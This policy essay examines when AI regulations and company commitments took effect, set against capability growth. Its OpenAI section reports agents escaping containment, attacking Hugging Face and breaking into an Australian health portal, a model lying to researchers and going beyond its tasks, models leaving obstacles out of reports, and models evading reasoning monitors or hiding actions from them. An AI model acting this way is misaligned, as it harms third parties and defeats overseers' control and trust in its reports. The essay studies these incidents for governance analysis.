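**Revisable rules.** The NIH loosened its guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated, and the Montreal Protocol's members tightened theirs as evidence of damage did. In both cases, a body had the authority to change the rules and regularly received new findings. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends making periodic review the default for new technologies, since regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing. Both cases support that advice and Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct.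 Revisability is also the feature that a legislature can most easily provide, because it can write review into the law but cannot choose how many developers or substitutes exist.

These patterns come from six well-known cases, so they can't show how often early action succeeds. Histories tend to leave out warnings that officials ignored without consequence and minor restrictions that worked. A fair test would start with every serious warning made in some period and track what followed each one. The features could also be signs that a problem was easier, rather than causes of better timing.

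The outcome without action is usually unknown too. Ozone is the best documented exception. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world where CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. The simulation was possible because the chemistry was well understood by then, but no comparable model exists for what would have happened without Asilomar.

Speed is the biggest obstacle to applying these cases to AI. The NIH's guidelines came two years after the scientists' letter, which is prompt for a government, but a measure that doubles every four months would double six times in that period. It would double nine times in the first three years of the EU's crop moratorium. Of the six technologies, only social media clearly grew at a rate close to that of AI measures. Facebook grew from about one million users at the end of 2004 to about 600 million at the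 end of 2010, doubling roughly every eight months. It had been open to the public for 19 years when Australia's age limit took effect. This is only one case, however, and user numbers measure adoption rather than capability.

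## How AI laws and company commitments have been timed

AI rules have a much shorter history than rules on CFCs or social media, but critics have already called some measures premature, others late, and several both. Five cases have clear enough dates to follow: OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2, the EU's AI Act, California's AI safety bills, Anthropic's promise to pause, and OpenAI's response to attacks by its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

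A measure may fail because it came at the wrong time, because it was badly designed, or because the people in charge did not want it enough. One rough test is to ask, as the epidemiologists did with lockdowns, whether the same measure would have worked on another date. The design was at fault if no date would have worked. If the measure would have worked on a date when the people in charge knew enough and had the power to act, but chose not to, they lacked the will.

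METR's time horizons show roughly how capable the leading models were at each point. The early figures, which nobody had at the time, are very approximate because METR estimated them years later and has since changed its tests.

| Date | Event | 50% time horizon of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | About 2 seconds |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | About 9 seconds |
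| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind | About 4 minutes |
| August and September 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, and California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | About 20 minutes |
| September 2025 | California adopts SB 53 | About 2 hours |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes its promise | About 12 hours |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | At least 16 hours |

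### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so at first it released only a version about one-twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others complained that withholding the model stopped academics from studying the risks that worried the company. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, trained their own copy of the full-size model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published it in August. When OpenAI released the original, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions.

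The fear was reasonable, but several years early. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, which were by then far more capable than GPT-2. Even then, the operations did not seem to have gained much of an audience by using AI.

OpenAI had already described its method in public, and the two graduates needed only six months to repeat the work. One could also argue from this that OpenAI acted too late, but the flaw was in the design of its plan. Withholding a model at any date can't protect anyone for long if other people can cheaply build the same thing.

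Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI a chance to look for misuse at each size before releasing a larger version. But machine-written text is hard to recognise, and OpenAI's detector missed about 5% of GPT-2's output. Checking a large sample of spam and propaganda from 2019 and 2020 for GPT-2's style would better show whether the danger was absent or just undetected.

The false alarm over GPT-2 did little harm, since it only delayed a research model by nine months. But it probably damaged OpenAI's credibility to some extent, and people still bring it up when a company calls a new model too dangerous to release.

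### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The draft classified AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses and set requirements for high-risk ones, such as hiring and credit scoring. This approach suited single-purpose tools much better than a model that can write code, give medical advice and screen job applicants.

EU member states had begun drafting rules for general-purpose models before ChatGPT appeared, and the European Parliament went further in 2023. The final law requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

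The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The first high-risk duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked European AI experts in mid-2024 about the law's prospects. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey run in several anonymous rounds to bring out disagreements instead of producing a single forecast. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. People from industry gave only two of the 22 responses in the first round and one of the 19 in the second.

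One expert participant said that the Act had taken several years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early, though this was an account of other people's opinions and not a finding of the panel. An opposing comment was that if regulators wait until a technology is widespread, the market may settle into an unsafe state that is even harder to change.

The panel as a whole worried more that regulation would be too slow. In the first round, 81% thought AI would likely develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. One respondent rejected the idea that regulation needs to keep up with each new technology, arguing that it sets out the values new technologies have to meet.

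About a third of the experts expected the Act's risk-based approach to suit increasingly capable general-purpose models, about a quarter didn't, and the rest were neutral. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the law useful as technology changed, 84% rated money and staff for enforcement as important, and 78% said the same of the power to update the rules through secondary legislation. Only half rated regulatory sandboxes, the restricted trials that economists have recommended, as important.

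If the experts are right, the date of the law matters less than what regulators do afterwards. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which legislators mostly wrote after ChatGPT's release, began on the planned date, but its rules for high-risk uses, which the Commission designed before the release, did not. This seems to give some further support to the people who thought the Act came too early.

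But the two halves also differ in design. High-risk duties depend on detailed technical standards from Europe's standards bodies, and the Commission gave the lack of finished standards as a main reason for the postponement. For general-purpose models, independent experts wrote a code of practice in less than a year. Politics may have mattered too, since Ojanen and colleagues describe the package containing the postponement as a response to growing geopolitical competition.

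The standards committees' records could help distinguish between these explanations. If committee members kept rewriting drafts because AI had changed, the law came too early. If the committees started late or had too few experts, the process was poorly designed, and a later law would have faced the same delay. If the drafts were nearly ready and governments postponed the duties anyway, the governments lacked the will.

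The Act's first duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, a gap that critics can cite as evidence that the Act came too late. The gap would probably have been even longer if a law had not already been under negotiation. The Commission's early proposal covered the wrong kind of system, but it gave legislators a text to amend.

### California's bills

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It covered AI models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, build in a way to shut a model down promptly and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if their models caused catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

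Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, he said, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill's rules didn't depend on whether a model was being used in a risky setting, and said that rules for such a young technology should be based on evidence and adaptable.

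The veto was partly an argument about timing, but Newsom's objection to the size threshold is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 exactly a year later. That bill, also by Wiener, applies above the same 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It has no shutdown requirement, compulsory audits or new liability for catastrophes.

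The important change between the bills was how much they demanded of companies. One explanation for the lighter demands is lack of will, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047. A fairer one may be that a misplaced threshold does less damage when the duties are light. In the meantime, Newsom had also asked a group of experts for a report, which recommended more transparency.

SB 1047 would have been fairly well timed for the models it covered. Most of its duties would have begun in January 2025, and the first public models above its threshold probably appeared within the next few months. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Between the veto of SB 1047 and the date SB 53 took effect, the longest time horizon grew from about 20 minutes to more than five hours, or about four doublings.

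It's less clear that this delay caused any harm. The strongest evidence that it did comes from OpenAI, which took about two and a half hours to stop a misbehaving training run in September 2026 and introduced a much faster central shutdown system only in November. SB 1047 would have required a prompt shutdown method almost two years earlier. But the bill set no time limit for a prompt shutdown, so OpenAI might have technically complied with the system that proved too slow. Records of what engineers at the large developers would have had to change in 2025 could show whether the bill would have made California safer or only added paperwork.

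Debate continued into 2026 over two other bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, about who checks AI companies. In its original form, SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies could certify developers, who would in return get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. California took up the supply of inspectors only after its transparency law, though it could have started earlier.

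### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was an if-then commitment, meaning that Anthropic promised to take a stated protective measure if a model reached a stated capability. The company also promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up.

Part of the policy worked as intended. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, stricter protections were already in place. Anthropic was not certain that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule this out.

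Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy, and it removed its promise to pause in version 3.0, in February 2026. It argued that pausing on its own would not make the world safer if less careful rivals continued. It also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to meet some of the security standards it had set for future models. It replaced the promise with public safety goals and regular risk reports. It would still consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its rivals.

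Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, found the change understandable but took it as a sign that methods for assessing risk were falling behind. He also feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could build gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Anthropic later pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. A more hostile critic, writing on the blog Tech Trenches, said the company would never have to keep that pledge.

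The policy may have come too early to be precise. In 2023 the best models could handle tasks of about four minutes, and Anthropic was writing rules for systems that nobody had seen. Amodei's complaint about misdirected compliance work supports this reading. But Anthropic also removed the promise at a bad time, when the longest time horizon had grown about 180-fold since 2023 and the promise might have begun to restrict something.

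Internal records from before February 2026 would help to show why Anthropic dropped the rule. If staff had found that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, or was about to, the company dropped the rule to avoid obeying it. If they honestly couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, the rule was badly designed, because a trigger has to be observable. If the thresholds were clear but no model was close to them, the company had adopted the rule before anyone needed it.

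Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it.

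Anthropic's reasoning was much the same as in the promise it had dropped nine months earlier. It decided that its safeguards were not good enough for the next generation of models, so it waited. It had never announced such a wait during the 29 months when the promise was in force. This suggests that the written rule was not the deciding factor, although the promise may have shaped the company's habits.

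At a four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can use up much of a company's lead, but it is much shorter than the time a law takes.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blog accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. Anthropic still released products as usual, including a new model in September and another in November. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes gives up money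 to do the right thing but considers even its best standards "woefully inadequate".

A critic could call the delay premature because no incident had prompted it and it gave competitors more time. An outside inspector with access to the training schedule could confirm the dates, but judging whether six weeks were enough would also require a standard, set in advance, for what the security and alignment work had to achieve.

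### OpenAI's agents and the two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible and then moved to shut them down, as Kahn recounts in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

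OpenAI had missed an earlier warning. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on 18 June an agent looking for data on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal. OpenAI found this only on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If it had noticed within three weeks, it would have had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

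On 18 August, OpenAI described its first response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. It had also widened its monitoring, which until then had focused on the work it considered riskiest. Under the new procedure, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity that triggered it unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

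OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the highest of which is called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, almost four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. The agents in the July attack did real damage before OpenAI had placed any model in that category. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was already rewriting the framework in August.

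OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September, another agent escaped containment during training. While trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post, it reached a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Mediafax reports that monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and that a human reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours after the escape.

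OpenAI then extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It announced the wider pause on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days seem to be counted from the day OpenAI stopped the affected run, so the wider pause was probably shorter. OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed, so for three weeks outsiders had reason to believe the pause was still in force.

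During the same weeks, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model described its work to users.

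That problem had not fully gone away. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra omitted obstacles from accounts of its work more often than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, but OpenAI has not published a comparison that would show this. The new model was also more dangerous. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, it ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

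#### Late, early or badly designed

There is a strong case that OpenAI acted too late. It widened its monitoring only after the July attack, and The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that the company has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Because OpenAI builds models that can find security flaws, it could have expected some of them to try to exploit those flaws.

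There is also a weaker case that some of these measures were excessive. *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна, 2026) summarises a statement in which OpenAI stresses that it paused in September even though it lost ground to competitors by doing so. Rivals could keep training during that time. The restrictions on GPT-6.2 also made it less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work, such as finding flaws so that others can fix them. If it turns out that such agents would have caused nothing worse than the known incidents, some of these measures will look excessive.

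But moving the date would have changed little about the September escape. OpenAI acknowledged in its incident report, as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. A two-week pause in May would have left the same gap if the engineers had made the same assumptions.

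Later tests suggest that OpenAI's first pause may have ended too soon, even if it also began too late. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. It had kept internet connections after July for a few services, such as logging and authentication, and the agents found flaws in almost every one of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI could have run such tests before restarting in August. It now trains its most capable models without any internet access.

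The slow shutdown looks like a fault in procedure. The 30-minute rule was a month old when the September run continued for two and a half hours. However, the rule applied only to highest-priority alerts, and Mediafax reports that the monitors did not always give escapes of this kind the expected severity. In some cases, when an agent did not get the information it was looking for, they took this as a sign that it had not escaped. It's therefore possible that nobody broke the rule.

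Lack of will is harder to rule out. The best evidence would be internal messages from before July showing whether staff asked for stronger isolation and how managers replied. Independent checks would help too. METR and the research group Redwood reported in October that, in a review earlier in 2026, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two groups had not verified the repairs.

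It is also uncertain whether the new safeguards will last. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning in some tests. He doubts that OpenAI's precautions would be enough when it mattered most. If he is right, safeguards introduced in time for September's model may already have been inadequate by November.

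### How long the responses took

The table compares the main delays. Some include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, so they are longer than the response lag alone.

| From | To | Time | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September escape | OpenAI stops the run | 2.5 hours | Almost none | Almost none |
| Start of the July attack | OpenAI finds that its agents did it | 9 days | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
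| Access to the Australian portal | OpenAI finds out | 54 days | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Introduction of SB 1047 | SB 53 takes effect | 23 months | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Launch of ChatGPT | First EU duties for general-purpose models | 32 months | 4.6 | 8 |
| Proposal of the AI Act | First high-risk duties, as postponed | 79 months | 11 | 20 |

California's law took almost exactly the 24 months used in the earlier examples, and it was weaker than the one Wiener first proposed. The EU is taking much longer. By the time its first high-risk duties take effect, the time horizon will have doubled at least 11 times, a 2,000-fold increase.

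Drafting in advance seems to help. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, partly because the legislature had already debated SB 1047. The EU likewise added its rules for general-purpose AI models to a bill already under consideration.

OpenAI got the timing wrong even though its models hardly improved in nine days and not at all in two and a half hours. Capability takes months to double, but an escaped agent can send thousands of requests in an hour, so a company has to contain it as fast as it acts. According to the dates on OpenAI's *Safety* page, the company has had a central system for this, called Control Room, since 9 November. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

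That figure doesn't include the time people take to give the order. In September a reviewer was looking at the case after 18 minutes, but the run didn't stop until more than two hours later. OpenAI has not said publicly how much of that time was spent deciding whether to stop the run and how much was spent stopping it. If most of it was spent deciding, the new system would have saved very little time.

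## Proposed rules for deciding when to act

A government or company that waits for a crisis before deciding what would justify action loses some of its response time to that decision. Researchers, lawyers and AI employees have proposed rules that would settle more of that decision beforehand. Under some proposals the trend alone would justify action, while others would require evidence of danger. A third group of proposals would slow AI progress so that everyone has longer to decide.

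### Act on the trend before harm appears

In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so governments should halt the most advanced AI development now rather than wait for a clearer sign. The book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Models may do nothing unmistakably alarming while they are weak enough to be harmless, and a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from.

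Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably involve a much weaker AI, and they might draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people get used to warnings. Around 2010, some expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people paid little attention.

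They wrote that in August 2025. People did more than shrug at the attack on Hugging Face a year later, but OpenAI's two-week pause didn't prevent the next escape.

The main objection to acting on a trend is that it produces harmful false alarms. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, point to nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably kept a clean source of energy too expensive and air pollution killed hundreds of thousands of people as a result. They accept that even a small chance of extinction could outweigh large ordinary benefits. But they doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower that chance, because authoritarian states would keep developing it. They add that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it may also carry extreme risks.

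*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) answers some of this by proposing a treaty that would bind other countries too and would last only until people can develop superintelligence safely. The paper concedes that the treaty would give up the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets, and that inspections might expose sensitive information, but it still prefers a treaty to a race.

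The treaty does less to address the problem of lost credibility. American health officials lost much of their authority within a year because of the swine flu programme, and a ban on superintelligence might have to last for decades. If the ban worked, nobody would see the disaster it had prevented, and governments would have to keep defending it against people who had begun to doubt the danger.

### Wait for evidence and build resilience

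By contrast, Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that society will see the harms of AI gradually and can respond to them as it has to those of other technologies. They argue that AI's benefits and risks come mostly from its use, and that people adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier examined about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely for safety reasons.

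Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero and more research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, in the same category. Estimates of its probability aren't based on similar past events or a precise model, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

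Instead they recommend resilience, meaning improving society's ability to cope with whatever happens. For example, the best protection against AI-written phishing emails is better mail filters and browsers, because a model that couldn't write a persuasive email would also be useless for honest work. They oppose nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful models, because it concentrates AI in a few companies.

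The main reply to the essay, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. Hospitals may be slow to buy AI tools for detecting sepsis, but one survey found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The most important early users will be the AI companies, which can use a new model for research immediately.

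The AI Futures Project also rejects treating speculative risk as a separate category. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, yet Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat that risk as speculative. The project's reply cites a column of 3 March 2020 by the economist Tyler Cowen, which contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of Covid-19, with "base-raters", who expected the world to stay roughly as it was. Most alarming extrapolations fail, so the base-raters had good reasons for their view, but they were wrong in this important case. The project concludes that deep uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if safety were certain.

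Covid-19 is a convenient example, as the AI Futures Project partly admits by mentioning the unfounded panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence. It began in a closed test environment, before any customer had used those agents, so slow adoption offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the remedy was the ordinary monitoring and security they recommend, and OpenAI's later safeguards were mostly of that kind. The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both support transparency rules, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and the reply describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". The two sides disagree about whether to restrict anything before there is evidence of serious harm.

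### Why a wake-up call may not help

Waiting for evidence works only if people recognise the evidence and respond sensibly. Many campaigners, including some who want strict rules, expect a shock to make their policies possible. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht gives several reasons to doubt this.

First, there may be no useful shock. Safeguards that stop amateurs could prevent all the small attacks, so the first visible attack might come from a determined group and be enormous. A near miss, such as a supplier who grows suspicious and refuses to ship a pathogen, rarely makes national news. Job losses could build up through slightly less hiring each year, with no single month bad enough for a headline.

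People may also fail to connect a disaster with AI. A cyberattack that relied on AI can look like the work of unusually good hackers, and governments might respond only by telling power companies to improve their security. Investigators took years to begin seriously discussing where Covid-19 came from. Leicht therefore wants more investment in the ability to trace AI's part in a disaster while the public is still paying attention.

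A shock can also lead to the wrong policy. Leicht cites France, which responded to German rearmament in the 1930s by building more of the Maginot Line, fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. If the first big AI scandal is about a faked video, lawmakers may write their main AI law about faked videos and resist reopening it later.

The events of 2026 partly support his view. OpenAI soon traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, but even with the agents' records, it took almost two months to discover the earlier intrusion in Australia. A criminal group would keep no such records for investigators.

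*Will there be warning shots?* similarly concludes that whoever has a plan ready when a shock comes has a great advantage, whether or not the plan fits what happened. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Covid-19 led to no comparable action against research that makes viruses more dangerous, and such research was still largely unhindered in 2025.

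### Commit in advance to triggers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, developed the idea of if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer that makes such a commitment, as Anthropic has, promises to have certain protections ready if a model reaches a stated capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to delay it until it had made sure that ordinary users couldn't get that help.

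A promise to act when a dangerous capability arrives appeals to people who disagree about when that will happen. Someone who thinks it is 20 years away gives up little by making the promise, and someone who expects it next year gets a promise they expect to matter soon. Winter and Bullock recommend the same approach for regulators, to avoid committing to detailed rules too early.

A commitment of this kind needs a trigger that people can observe, a prepared response, and a safety margin between the trigger and the dangerous level. The margin has to cover the growth that occurs between tests and during the response, as well as any capability that the test fails to reveal. In the terms of the doubling formula, the dangerous level must be at least this many times the trigger level:

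2^((response lag + time between tests) / doubling time) × testing error

Suppose the response takes six months, tests take place every four months, capability doubles every four months, and the test reveals only half of what a model can do. The margin is then 2^2.5 × 2, or about 11, so the trigger should be at 9% of the dangerous level. If the response takes 18 months instead, the margin rises to about 90 and the trigger must be at 1.1%. A model at that level shows so little sign of danger that the commitment is hardly different from acting on the trend. Preparing the response in advance shortens it, so the trigger can be set closer to the dangerous level, where a positive result is stronger evidence of danger and false alarms are rarer.

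Tests can miss the trigger, though, because models may detect that they are being tested or because the results are unclear. A developer can instead begin the response once it can no longer rule the capability out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This causes more false alarms, but an unclear test then leads to protection instead of delay.

It's harder to stop a company from changing its promise. A trigger is easy to accept while it is far away and becomes harder to accept when it is about to go off, which is also when competitors press hardest. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Winter and Bullock note that even a group of companies with excellent shared standards would have no legal power over a member that broke them. A law could make the standards binding, and an outside body could run the tests, but the trigger would then depend on a legislature acting early.

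### Build capacity now and regulate later

Winter and Bullock think governments can avoid much of this argument for now. Their strategy, which they call radical optionality, is to hold off on heavy regulation while spending whatever it takes to become able to regulate well. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the institute's official announcement of the essay, lists four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, with effects at least comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, may arrive within ten years.
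2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years.

If these hold, a government that waits until the need is obvious will act too late, while one that writes detailed rules today will probably get them wrong. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock find a more recent example in SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, which covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update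 a definition much faster than a legislature can.

They favour measures that place little burden on developers, such as reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models and better security against theft. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. They would also pay for far more expert staff. The UK's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, which they still consider much too little. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure, because the other 5% could improve what they consider the most important transition in human history.

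Libertarians object that a government with the power to intervene will start to see reasons to use it. Bullock (2026) admits that he can't promise this won't happen, but expects companies to prefer competent, targeted regulation if the public suddenly demands action. Elected politicians would have to supervise the agencies.

The opposite worry, that the government won't use its capacity in time, matters more for timing. A reader who replied to Bullock praised him for separating building capacity from using it, and said that deciding when to use it is harder. The strategy sets no date or threshold for that decision, although Winter and Bullock mention if-then rules as one option. They chose not to recommend wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries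 to punish the company over a contract negotiation.

That is a good reason for restraint, but an agency could have excellent staff and a worrying test result and still have no legal power to stop anything until Congress passed a law. By Winter and Bullock's own count, Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. They answer that a well-informed government will at least act faster and less clumsily than an unprepared one. This is probably true, provided the government keeps paying for the capacity, which it failed to do with Leavitt's vaccine factories.

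### Slow the growth itself

The other rules are meant to fit a response into the time available, while pacing is meant to create more time. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that capability could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, but they did not ask for a pause.

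Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) offers the US government four options, to be tried roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary ban on making the most advanced models more capable, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the ban by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. The group's longer-term plan, *AI 2040*, is a scenario in which the US and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told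 Axios' *First look* that companies should disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders can check their work.

#### Rivals

The most common objection is that China would keep going and take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

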